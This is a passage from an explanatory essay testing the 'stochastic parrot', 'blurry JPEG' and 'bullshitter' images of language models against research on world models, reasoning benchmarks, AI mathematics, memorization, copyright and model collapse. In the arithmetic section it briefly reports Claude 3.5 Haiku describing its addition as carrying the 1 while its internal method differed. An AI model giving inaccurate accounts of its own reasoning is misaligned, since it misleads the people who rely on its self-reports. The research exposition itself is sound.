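This evidence is partly dated, because searches of this kind need the full training text, and the companies with the strongest models don't publish theirs. But the results show that counting short sequences explains only part of what even small transformers do.

### A board the model never saw

If a model's output isn't a patchwork of stored sequences, it may come from some internal representation of what the text is about. The best-known test of this uses the board game Othello. A player places a disc on an 8-by-8 board, and every opposing disc caught in a straight line between it and another of the player's discs changes color. The disc on a square can change color many times, so whether a move is legal depends on the whole game so far.

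Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, only to predict the next move in lists of Othello moves. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square on which a player can move, such as "A4". The researchers didn't give it the rules or a picture of the board, and the training games consisted of random legal moves, so the model had no strategy to learn. After training on 20 million games, its top choice was illegal about once in 10,000 predictions. It did almost as well on games that began with an opening move the researchers had removed from the training data, which rules out simple recall of past games.

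They then trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to report whether each square was black, white or empty. It was wrong on fewer than 2% of squares. A probe can pick up information that a model doesn't use, so the researchers also altered the activity until the probe read one disc as the opposite color, then checked which moves the model predicted. The predictions matched the legal moves on the altered board, even for positions that no real game could reach. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) concludes that the model represents the board and that this representation has a causal effect on its predictions.

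Li and colleagues needed a fairly complicated probe, so the probe itself might have computed the state of the board. Nanda and colleagues largely removed this doubt in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) by showing that a much simpler probe works if it classifies each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the experiment with seven language models, including versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen. The models learned similar features of the board, and accuracy reached 99% in a test that linked those features to the board without labeled examples.

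Later critics mostly accept that the information is there but question how orderly it is. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024) found many narrow rules, each for a particular arrangement of discs, rather than a single general procedure. Keyon Vafa and colleagues, in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), trained a transformer on the turn-by-turn routes of New York taxis. The model gave valid directions nearly every time, but the street map they implied contained roads that don't exist. When the researchers closed 1% of the streets and forced detours, the share of valid routes fell to about two thirds.

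The taxi model warns against reading too much into Othello, because it shows that a model can perform almost perfectly on ordinary cases with a picture of the world that fails just outside them. Still, a patchy map is different from a list of remembered routes, and an n-gram model has nothing like the Othello model's board.

### Irrelevant kiwis and tall towers

The most cited evidence for the recombination claim comes from problems that a model solves in one form and fails in another. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple turned 100 grade-school word problems from a popular test into templates and filled in new names and numbers. Somebody who understands a problem should do equally well on every version. Most models did somewhat worse with new numbers, though GPT-4o's accuracy barely changed.

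Accuracy fell further when the researchers added a clause that sounds relevant but isn't. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but some models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. The largest drop in accuracy was about 65 percentage points, in Microsoft's small model Phi-3-mini. Even o1-preview, an early version of OpenAI's o1, lost 17.5 points. Subtracting the kiwis looks a lot like pattern matching, since a number in a "but" clause usually has to be used in school problems.

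The Apple group followed this in June 2025 with *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested reasoning models on puzzles that can be made steadily larger. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The models did well on small towers, but their accuracy collapsed to zero on larger ones. Near the size where accuracy collapsed, they also wrote less reasoning, although they had room for more. Giving them the solution procedure in the prompt didn't help.

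Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, written with the help of a Claude model and partly as a joke. He pointed out that some of the larger river-crossing problems have no solution, and that the Apple group had counted the models' failure to solve them as errors. That objection was decisive for the river-crossing puzzle. He also pointed out that a tower of 15 disks takes 32,767 moves, more than the models could write out within their output limits. When he asked for a program that prints the moves, the models wrote a correct one. The length limit doesn't explain everything, because the models were already failing at 10 disks, where the full answer has 1,023 moves and fits easily. But most people would also slip somewhere when writing out 1,023 moves by hand, and nobody would conclude from this that they were reciting.

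Newer models have moved well beyond school arithmetic. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) recalls that a few years ago people mocked leading models for failing to multiply numbers reliably, and that by mid-2025 models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which sets new problems every year and requires full proofs. That result came about a month after *The Illusion of Thinking*. It is hard to reconcile with the view that models can only handle problems close to ones they have seen, though it doesn't measure how current models respond to irrelevant details like the small kiwis, and they may still have weaknesses of that kind.

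### The mathematics of 2026

Open problems are an even harder test, because their solutions can't be in the training data. At first, AI's results on them roughly fit the parrot image. Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* describes a stage when models helped settle minor problems, many from a list of 1,179 conjectures left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The models mostly searched the literature and combined existing theorems, though they also produced at least two original proofs.

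By August, OpenAI had announced solutions to ten major problems. Gowers (2026), in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, called the solutions extraordinarily impressive and looked for a pattern in what models could do. Models could prove difficult statements, but in nearly all of the most famous problems they had solved, someone had conjectured that every object of a certain type has some property, and the model found a counterexample. That would have left a possible way to defend the recombination claim, since a fast program might find a counterexample by trying a great many candidates.

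The pattern didn't last. On 6 October, OpenAI released 372 results on open problems from most areas of mathematics. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that the company had posed about 4,000 problems to its model, and that only 21% of the results are counterexamples. OpenAI lists 63% of the problems in the release as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. Of the results, 42% have a complete proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI withdrew three proofs within days and repaired 14 others.

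djbinder's analysis, from December, ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 fell in the previous six months, which is more than between 1992 and 2025. Among the top 300, counterexamples make up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results of the past decade. Techno | Phil | oSoph's *Mathematical Proofs by AI* (2026) quotes a further count from the analysis. Of 95 top-300 problems solved in 2026, people working without AI solved seven.

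Roman Sauer's comment on the October results, in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), shows what recombination might mean at this level. His favorite trick is to replace a manifold, a type of smooth space, with an object from ergodic theory, a different branch of mathematics. He found this trick, along with two papers that develop it, in OpenAI's "deeply creative" solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". So the model did reuse existing material, but Sauer also repeats the common wisdom that mathematicians each have only a few tricks, which they keep reusing. The stochastic parrots paper was about stitching together linguistic forms, meaning words and phrases. Recognizing that a method from one field will work on an unrelated problem means recombining ideas, which people usually admire in a mathematician.

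The most famous result came on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with Claude models. The hypothesis concerns how regularly the prime numbers are distributed. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) explains it for general readers as the claim that one can estimate the number of primes up to n by treating each integer x as prime with probability 1/ln(x), with an error not much larger than the square root of n. Up to one million, this estimate is about 78,627 and the true number is 78,498. Aaronson meant the title ironically and had to add a note saying so after readers complained that it demeaned the models.

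The proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean and has no readable version. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. The communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library confirmed the proof the next day. They checked that the formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the hypothesis, that the code compiles and proves that statement, and that it doesn't exploit a bug in the checker. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, adds that the communities ran several independent checkers, and that the code is probably longer than all the Lean code people had ever written. Their announcement, quoted in Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026), expresses "full confidence"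 that the proof is correct.

The recombination claim is harder to defend for the October results than for the Riemann proof. For the Riemann proof, a defender could argue with some force that a model stitching fragments together at random will sometimes produce a valid step, and that Lean rejects the rest. Alpöge also guided the work for months, so it is hard to say which ideas came from the model. But most of the October results came from a single prompt, according to a Quanta Magazine report that Torres summarizes. More than half had no complete Lean proof, and Leech and colleagues estimate that a result took about three hours of ordinary computing on average. Random stitching would not produce a research-level proof in that time, even with a filter, because there are far too many possible wrong steps.

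The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, object on different grounds. For most of history, they argue, proving a theorem required grasping the ideas that make it true. Mathematicians could understand a proof and pass it on, and anyone with the training could go through it and be convinced without trusting anyone else. Seventeen million lines of code don't offer this. Aaronson partly agrees and expects mathematicians will need years to extract the ideas and explain them in their own terms.

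This is a serious point about what mathematics is for, but it concerns what human readers get from the proof. It doesn't show whether the model recombined word sequences, because a proof that nobody can follow could come from a system with excellent understanding or from one with none. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI made a remark closer to the parrot image when he told The Washington Post that the weakness of current models is understanding why mathematicians are working on a problem at all, because the models lack a broader agenda. That is a limit on the model itself, but a fairly narrow one, since a student who can prove a theorem without knowing why anyone cares about it has still understood something.

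### The octopus

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made the main argument for the claim that models have no access to meaning in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), a year before the parrot got its name. They define meaning as a relation between expressions and communicative intents, a set of pairs (e, i) where e is something one can say and i is what a speaker can use it to get across. Intents, such as a wish to have a window opened, are about things outside language. A model trained only on text is given only the first half of each pair, and Bender and Koller conclude that it cannot learn the relation from any amount of text.

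They illustrate this with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns and eventually learns to predict how B will respond to A. O then cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

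Small talk goes well. A then invents a coconut catapult and sends B instructions for building one. O has no idea what a coconut is and couldn't build anything from the instructions, but it can reply with something like "Cool idea, great job!", and A will probably be satisfied. Then a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon from them. Nothing in the earlier messages resembles this, so O has no useful answer. According to Bender and Koller, O seemed to understand because A made sense of its replies.

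The bear scene has turned out to be a poor forecast, if it is read as one. Any current chatbot can give sensible advice about bears and sticks and can discuss catapults at length. Bender and Koller have a fair reply, which is that the web contains a lot of advice about bears, while O had only two people's conversations. The mathematics of 2026 is harder to explain this way, because the model had to produce something useful that no one had written. But mathematics may also be the subject where a system can get furthest using form alone, since a computer can check a proof without knowing what a prime number is. The results are therefore strong evidence against the claim that models only recombine existing text, and weaker evidence against the claim about meaning.

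Another answer is that current models learn from more than text. Bender and Koller restricted their argument to training on form alone, and allowed that a system could learn meaning if its data connected words to something else. Their example is a system trained on Java programs without seeing what the programs do when run. Many models now also train on images, and much of post-training rewards them for code that passes its tests when run. So even if the argument is sound, it applies to a text-only base model and doesn't settle whether a chatbot in 2026 has learned meaning.

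Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill reject the definition in *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022). They argue that a word's meaning depends largely on how the concept behind it relates to other concepts. People use words such as "justice" or "electron" well without having pointed at one, and a model could learn many of the same relations from text. Othello-GPT provides some support for this. Much like the octopus, it receives only move names from a game it can't see, yet it forms a working representation of the board. The comparison is limited because a list of moves completely determines the position on an Othello board, while no amount of talk about coconuts determines everything about them.

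Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, look for signs of understanding inside the models. They start from the idea, common in philosophy, that understanding something means grasping how its parts connect, and they distinguish three levels. A model has conceptual understanding if it connects different appearances of the same thing. It has understanding of the state of the world if it connects concepts into facts and keeps track of changes. It has principled understanding if it finds a rule that unifies many facts.

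Their main example for concepts is a feature that Anthropic researchers found in Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. It becomes active when a text mentions the Golden Gate Bridge by name or by a description such as "the colored bridge in SF". It also responds to mentions in many languages and to pictures of the bridge. It is most active only for that bridge, so it isn't a general feature for bridges or landmarks. A skeptic could still call this a correlation, since any system that predicts text well will contain something that varies with the topic. The researchers therefore fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum. Before the change, the model answered questions about its physical form by saying it had none. Afterward, it said that it was the Golden Gate Bridge, with "its beautiful orange color, towering towers, and sweeping suspension cables".

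As evidence that networks can learn rules, Beckmann and Queloz point to grokking. A small network trains on a task and for a long time appears only to memorize the examples, doing badly on new ones. Then it suddenly starts to get new examples right, and its internal workings usually become simpler at the same time, as if a general method had replaced a long list of cases. A system that could only tally word sequences would have no general method to switch to.

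Bender and Koller addressed this type of reply in 2020. They accepted that a network's internal representations capture similarities of meaning, but considered this only a weak reflection of meaning itself, since the representations lack an interpretation and wouldn't enable anyone to build a coconut catapult. The evidence is much stronger now. In 2020 it was mostly that similar words had similar numbers, whereas the bridge feature is specific, works across languages and images, and changes the model's output. But none of this shows that a model has communicative intents, which meaning requires by Bender and Koller's definition. So people who accept all the experimental results can still disagree about whether a model has access to meaning, depending on whether they think meaning requires a speaker who intends to communicate something or only a system that connects words to the right things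 in the right way.

Beckmann and Queloz think that a model's more sophisticated mechanisms exist alongside memorized fragments, n-gram statistics and shallow rules of thumb, so one has to ask which of them is at work in a given task rather than expect a single verdict for the whole model. A model could use a general method for one word problem and, in the next, wrongly subtract five small kiwis from the total because a number followed the word "but".

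## The blurry JPEG: language models as lossy compression

In 2013, workers at a German construction company photocopied the floor plan of a house and noticed that the original gave the areas of three rooms as 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square meters, while the copy gave 14.13 for all three. Chiang opens his essay on ChatGPT with this incident. The Xerox machine compressed each scanned page by finding similar-looking patches, storing one of them and reusing it in place of the others. It had treated the three labels as the same patch. Because the wrong numbers were sharp and easy to read, they were harder to spot as errors than a smudge would have been.

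### From the copier to the chatbot

Chiang then asks readers to imagine that they are about to lose internet access and want to save all the text on the web, but their server has only 1% of the space needed. They write a program that finds statistical regularities in the text and stores those instead of the words. The program can't quote the text exactly, but it can answer questions with the gist of it. Chiang thinks ChatGPT is a lot like this program.

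The comparison offers an explanation for hallucinations, the false statements that models present as fact. A program that has to reconstruct a text after discarding 99% of it will make up much of the result. Like the room labels, the inventions look plausible, so a reader can find them only by comparing the text with the original. Chiang adds that compression programs often fill gaps by interpolation, for example by giving a lost pixel the average color of its neighbors. On this view, ChatGPT does something similar when it describes losing a sock in the dryer in the style of the Declaration of Independence.

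If hallucinations are compression artifacts, models should make more of them about subjects that the web seldom mentions. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) tested a similar prediction in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*. For each trivia question, they counted the pretraining documents that mention both the subject of the question and its answer. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around ten such documents and more than 55% when there were around 10,000. GPT-3's false claim that Dmitry Utkin sat in the Russian parliament fits this pattern, since English-language pages about Utkin were rare at the time. The comparison to compression doesn't explain why a model makes up an answer instead of saying that it doesn't know. The next section covers other explanations for this.

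Chiang's most original point in the essay is about paraphrase. A lossless ChatGPT would answer every question by quoting a web page, and people would think of it as a slightly better search engine. The real ChatGPT rephrases, so it resembles a student who puts ideas into her own words, which teachers take as a sign of understanding. Losing the exact wording therefore makes the program look smarter. This is a good reason not to accept paraphrase as proof of understanding, but it has no bearing on other evidence, such as a correct solution to a previously unsolved problem.

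### Prediction as compression

Part of the comparison is literally true, because any program that predicts text can also compress it. The trick is to spend few bits on tokens the model expects and many on tokens that surprise it. A token with probability p costs

−log₂ p bits

so tokens with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 cost 1, 2 and 3 bits, or 6 bits together. In the earlier example about the horse and the cow, "barn" had a probability of 66% and would cost 0.6 bits, while "house", at 10%, would cost 3.3. This is the pretraining loss in different units, since that loss used natural logarithms and this formula uses base 2. As *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) points out, a model with a lower loss on a text can therefore compress the text into fewer bits.

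A method called arithmetic coding turns these costs into an actual file. It starts with the line from 0 to 1 and divides it into slices, one for each token in the vocabulary, each as wide as the token's probability. It keeps the slice for the token that comes first in the text. Then it asks the model for the next set of probabilities, divides the slice it kept in the same way, and continues. For the three tokens above, the result might look like this:

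| Token in the text | Probability | Slice that remains | Width |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 1/2 | 0 to 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Second | 1/4 | 1/8 to 1/4 | 1/8 |
| Third | 1/8 | 15/64 to 16/64 | 1/64 |

Six binary digits are enough to identify a slice of this width. Here they are 001111, which is 15 in binary. To unpack the file, a second computer with the same model reads the digits as the number 15/64 and finds that it lies in the first token's slice. It gives that token to the model, gets the next probabilities, and repeats until it has recovered the text exactly. The slices rarely line up with binary digits this neatly, but the mismatch adds less than two bits to the ideal length, however long the text is.

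Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, built compressors of this kind from existing models and tested them on a gigabyte of English Wikipedia. The ordinary compression program gzip reduced the text to 32.3% of its original size. Chinchilla 70B, a language model from Google DeepMind, reduced it to 8.3%, although it processed only 2,048 bytes at a time. But unpacking the file also requires Chinchilla, whose 70 billion parameters take up 140 gigabytes. With the parameters included, the compressed gigabyte is about 14,000% of its original size.

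A language model paired with an arithmetic coder can reconstruct text exactly, which corrects a detail in Chiang's essay. Chiang writes that models like ChatGPT aren't eligible for the Hutter Prize, which rewards lossless compression of a gigabyte of Wikipedia, partly because they don't reconstruct the text precisely. He gives the record at the time as 115 megabytes. Chinchilla's 83 megabytes would have beaten that, but the prize also counts the size of the program that unpacks the file, which would have to include the model, and the model is too large.

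Chinchilla was trained almost entirely on text, but it also compressed patches of photographs to less than half their size, while the image format PNG compressed them to 58.5%. It compressed recorded speech better than the audio format FLAC. A blurry copy of the web would be little use for compressing a photograph that isn't on it, so the model must have inferred the regularities of each file from the part it had already processed. Marcus Hutter set up the prize because he believed that the best compression requires understanding the text. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* gives this some support. It found that models which compress unfamiliar text better also score higher on tests of ability, and that the relationship is nearly linear.

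### What the parameters can hold

The compression so far is lossless. To restore Wikipedia, the decoder needs both the model and the 83 megabytes of code, which identifies the real text among the many plausible ones. A chatbot loses information because it has only the model. If someone feeds random bits to the decoder instead of the code, it still produces fluent text, in the same way that a chatbot samples an answer. How closely that text matches the original depends on how much the parameters retain.

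In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured this by training small models on random sequences of tokens. Random data has no patterns, so a model can predict it better than chance only by storing it. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, which comes to 11 bits per token and 704 bits per sequence. If a trained model can encode a sequence in 100 bits, it must be storing the other 604. As they trained on more sequences, the total that a model stored rose and then leveled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

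For a model with 8 billion parameters, this gives

8 × 10⁹ × 3.6 bits ≈ 2.9 × 10¹⁰ bits ≈ 3.6 gigabytes

Morris and colleagues mention a recent model of this size trained on 15 trillion tokens. At roughly four bytes per token, that is about 60 terabytes of text, or 17,000 times what the parameters could hold, which leaves one bit per 520 tokens. Compressing the text first wouldn't help much. Even at the 8.9% that Delétang and colleagues got from a model of similar size, the text would take up more than 5 terabytes. Chiang's imaginary server kept one part in a hundred, so his essay greatly understated the loss.

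The estimate comes from models with at most 20 million parameters, so it may not apply to the 8-billion-parameter model, which is 400 times larger. Other estimates are lower. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an earlier estimate of about 2 bits per parameter, based on invented facts, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits from an experiment modeled on the one by Morris and colleagues. At 0.8 bits per parameter, the 8-billion-parameter model would hold only 0.8 gigabytes. By any of these estimates, the model's capacity is thousands of times smaller than its training text.

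The JPEG comparison fits less well once a model runs out of room. A JPEG that has to fit into a smaller file gets blurrier. When Morris and colleagues trained models on real text, the models mostly memorized until the data exceeded their capacity. After that, the models retained less about each passage and got better at predicting text they had never seen. One theory, according to Morris and colleagues, is that a model that can't store its examples one by one has to find what they have in common. Chiang similarly says that an ideal compressor could drop many words from pages about physics if it knew that force equals mass times acceleration.

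### Passages that stay sharp

A language model can reproduce some passages word for word, because training doesn't spread the available bits evenly. Chiang's claim that you will never get an exact quotation from one is true for most text, which the model has too little room to store exactly.

A short match is weak evidence of memorization, since a model can produce a common phrase by chance. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) gives the usual minimum length as 50 tokens, or about 37 words. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) used passages of this length to test 14 models on 200 books. Most of the models had memorized little or nothing of most of the books, but Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta released in 2024, had memorized *1984* and *Harry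 Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* almost completely. Given only the first few words of the Harry Potter book, it produced a nearly exact copy of all 304 pages.

Despite such cases, Llama 3.1 70B had memorized on average only about 0.6% of the passages in a random sample from a collection of nearly 200,000 books. It had memorized less than 0.4% of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the authors who sued Meta. Memorization also varies between models of similar size. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized about 49% of *The Alchemist*, while similarly sized models from DeepSeek and Alibaba had memorized about 4% and 6%. Models tend to memorize popular books best, probably because passages from them appear on many web pages and so occur repeatedly in the training data.

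Cooper and colleagues also checked their test for false positives. They ran it on Llama with books published in 2025, after Meta had finished training the model, and the only memorized text they found was copyright notices and popular quotations. For another check, they used Phi 4, a Microsoft model whose training data didn't include whole copyrighted books. From the book they tested, it could reproduce only famous quotations, such as a passage from the King James Bible.

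These results are compatible with a model losing nearly all of its training text. *The Great Gatsby* has about 271,000 characters and would compress to about 22 kilobytes at Chinchilla's rate. If 3.6 bits per parameter holds for a 70-billion-parameter model, the model has a capacity of about 31 gigabytes, and the novel would take up less than a millionth of it. A photograph that is mostly blurred but has a few perfectly sharp patches would be a better comparison than an evenly blurred one.

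*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* claims far more memorization than this, reporting that leading commercial models can reproduce up to 85–90% of a book after further training. Cooper rejects that figure because it counts every run of five matching words, even a phrase like "two cups on the table", and pools matches from about 100 times as much generated text as the book contains. The paper also reports some exact passages of several hundred words. Cooper accepts these as genuine and considers it well established that some commercial models, not just open ones, have memorized a great deal of copyrighted text.

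Courts have had to decide whether a model that can reproduce a work contains a copy of it. In November 2025, the Munich Regional Court ruled against OpenAI in a case that the German music rights organization GEMA had brought over song lyrics. Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI*, reports that the court counted both the memorization of the lyrics in the model and their appearance in an answer as reproduction. In Mondaq's account of the case, the memorized tokens had probabilities "often close to 100%". At 99% per token, a 50-token passage takes less than one bit to encode, while an ordinary passage of that length would take well over 100 bits at Chinchilla's rate. In this sense, nearly all the information needed to restore the lyrics was already in the model. The case is pending before a higher court, according to the summary *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional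 Court Munich I)*.

A week earlier, the High Court in London had reached a different conclusion in a case about images. Adde (2026), in *Getty Images v Stability AI*, explains that Getty's claim failed because, on the evidence, the parameters of the image generator Stable Diffusion had never stored copies of Getty's photographs. Tobitt (2025) reported in Press Gazette that Getty got permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy", and Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* previewed the appeal hearing in November 2026. The two rulings differ partly because the lyrics could be recovered from OpenAI's models, while the English court found no stored photographs.

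The Munich court went further in July 2026, when it ruled for GEMA against the music generator Suno. According to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026), the court compared the model to a JPEG image or an MP3 file. Chiang had used the JPEG comparison to challenge claims about what ChatGPT understands, but in copyright law it helps the plaintiff, because a lossy copy of a song is still a copy.

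### Adding numbers

Chiang uses arithmetic to ask whether compression can amount to understanding. The best way to compress a file with a million worked examples would be to derive the rules of arithmetic and store a calculator, which could restore every example and solve new ones too. GPT-3 hadn't derived those rules. It could almost always add or subtract two-digit numbers, but its accuracy fell to 10% with five digits, and its mistakes suggested that it didn't carry the 1. Few web pages contain "245 + 821", so Chiang accepts that GPT-3 wasn't just repeating memorized answers, but he calls what it had learned a "superficial approximation of the real thing".

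When he wrote this, hardly anyone had looked inside a network to see how it adds. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) soon did so for a very small network in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. The network learned addition modulo 113, which works like a clock with 113 hours, so 100 + 20 gives 7. The researchers trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. After a long period of memorization, it began to get the other sums right too, another case of grokking.

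The researchers then worked out what the network had learned. It represents each number as an angle on a circle and adds two numbers by combining their angles, using the rules for sines and cosines that students learn in trigonometry. It does this on several circles at once, which turn at different speeds. The score it gives to a possible answer c for the sum a + b is roughly

score(c) ≈ Σₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

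where each k stands for one of the circles. When c is the right answer, every cosine equals 1 and the total is as high as it can be. For a wrong answer, the cosines disagree and the total is lower. This method works for every pair of numbers, including the 70% the network never saw. In Chiang's terms, the network had replaced a list of examples with a calculator, though it was a tiny network that trained on nothing else.

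Language models seem to use messier versions of this. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) found that three open models with 6 to 8 billion parameters represent numbers on a helix, which combines circles with a straight line for overall size, and add partly by rotating along it. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) gives a less flattering description, tracing answers to many individual neurons that each follow a narrow rule. For 226 − 68, for example, one neuron activates because the result lies between 150 and 180, and others respond to other features of the numbers. No single rule gives the answer, but together the rules favor 158. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics" and conclude that the models neither memorize the answers nor follow a general algorithm.

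Lindsey and colleagues found a clearer division of labor in Claude 3.5 Haiku. To add 36 and 59, the model uses two paths at once. One estimates the approximate sum, and the other works out the last digit exactly, from the fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described carrying the 1, the method taught in school. During training, it had evidently learned the explanation from text and the method separately. The last-digit features also activate when no one has asked for a sum, for instance when the model predicts the year of a journal article from the volume number.

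Chiang was right that GPT-3 hadn't learned to add the way people do, and "superficial approximation" fairly describes some of the neurons Nikankin and colleagues found. The phrase fits the exact last-digit path in Claude poorly, and it doesn't fit the small network at all. These experiments mostly used short numbers, which the models had to add without writing out the steps. A chatbot in 2026 can write out the steps of a longer sum or pass it to a calculator, so the limits of its internal method matter much less than they did for GPT-3.

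### Copies of copies

A JPEG loses more detail each time it is resaved. By analogy, a model trained on another model's output should be a blurrier copy. Chiang predicted that OpenAI would make every effort to keep such text out of GPT-4's training data. OpenAI hasn't described that data in enough detail for anyone to check his prediction. But others can still apply Chiang's test of whether companies will train new models on what their models write. He thought passing it would probably take a major breakthrough.

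In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it generate text, trained the next model on that text, and continued for several generations. The output got steadily worse, an effect the researchers called model collapse. Given a prompt about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colors.

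Rare things disappear first. Suppose a word makes up one in 1,000 words of the original text, and each generation of model is trained only on a sample of 1,000 words produced by the last. The chance that the first sample doesn't contain the word is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. A model that copies word frequencies would then give it a probability of zero, and the word could never return. Common words survive much longer, so the text grows more uniform before it turns into nonsense.

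This much supports Chiang. The result depends on each generation replacing the data of the one before, however, and the damage was much smaller when Shumailov and colleagues kept 10% of the original text in every round. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) pursued this in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, arguing that synthetic text is added to the web without deleting what people wrote. They worked out what happens in linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to data. If new data replaces the old, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations. If the data accumulates, the error after n generations is the original error multiplied by

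1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. Their experiments with small language models showed the same difference.

Synthetic text can still do harm. In *Strong Model Collapse* (2024), Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues showed for simple models that even a small fixed share of synthetic data can prevent a larger training set from improving the result. An overlapping group found a remedy in *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024): have a person or a program select the better outputs before training on them. The selection can help even if it is imperfect.

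AI companies mix synthetic text with human writing and select which synthetic text to use. Microsoft's *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) says that synthetic data made up 40% of the tokens in pretraining. Much of it came from OpenAI's GPT-4o, yet Phi-4, a far smaller model than the leading ones of the time, outscored GPT-4o on a test of competition mathematics, 80.4% to 74.6%, whereas a photocopy can't be sharper than its original. In 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 partly on about 600,000 worked answers from an earlier version, after filtering out wrong ones, and used the same answers to improve smaller models. Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes using the company's older models to generate trillions of tokens of textbooks, exercises and code.

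Paraphrase, which Chiang says makes a lossy copy look clever, has also turned out to be useful training material. In *Kimi K2* (2025), Moonshot AI compared two ways of training a model on the facts in a set of encyclopedia articles. Ten passes over the original text produced 23.8% correct answers on a test of short factual questions. One pass over ten rewordings of each article, written by another model, produced 28.9%.

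Unlike resaving a JPEG, each of these methods adds something. A program that checks answers adds information about which ones are right, even if the model that wrote them was wrong most of the time. A model that rewords an article has the article in its input, so it doesn't have to reconstruct the facts from memory. The analogy with copies of copies therefore holds for unchecked text that a model produces from memory. For checked or reworded text, Chiang's own condition for giving up the comparison has largely been met.

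Companies also want text from one another's models. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, so they could train their own models on its answers. If the accusation is correct, these companies thought a language model's output was worth considerable effort to get, even though they could already use text from the web.

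## The bullshitter: whether chatbots are indifferent to truth

According to the bullshitter image, a language model invents an answer when it could say that it doesn't know because it has no concern for truth, so a gap in its knowledge makes no difference to how it continues writing. Philosophers have debated this claim in journals since 2024, and experimenters have tested parts of it, though not always the parts the philosophers were debating.

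### Liars and bullshitters

Harry Frankfurt's essay *On Bullshit* (1986) distinguishes bullshit from lying by the speaker's attitude to truth. Liars have to keep track of what they think is true in order to lead other people away from it. Bullshitters say whatever suits their purpose without caring whether it's true. Fisher (2024), in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, gives the example of a politician who visits a town and says that its people make it the wonderful place it is. The town may owe everything to its natural resources, but the politician neither knows nor cares, as long as the audience takes the remark as sincere.

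The remark could be true and still be bullshit. Bullshitters hide their lack of interest in whether what they say is true. In a passage that Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* reproduces, Frankfurt writes of the bullshitter that "the truth-values of his statements are of no central interest to him". Frankfurt considered this indifference a greater threat to truth than lying, because a liar at least treats the truth as something that matters.

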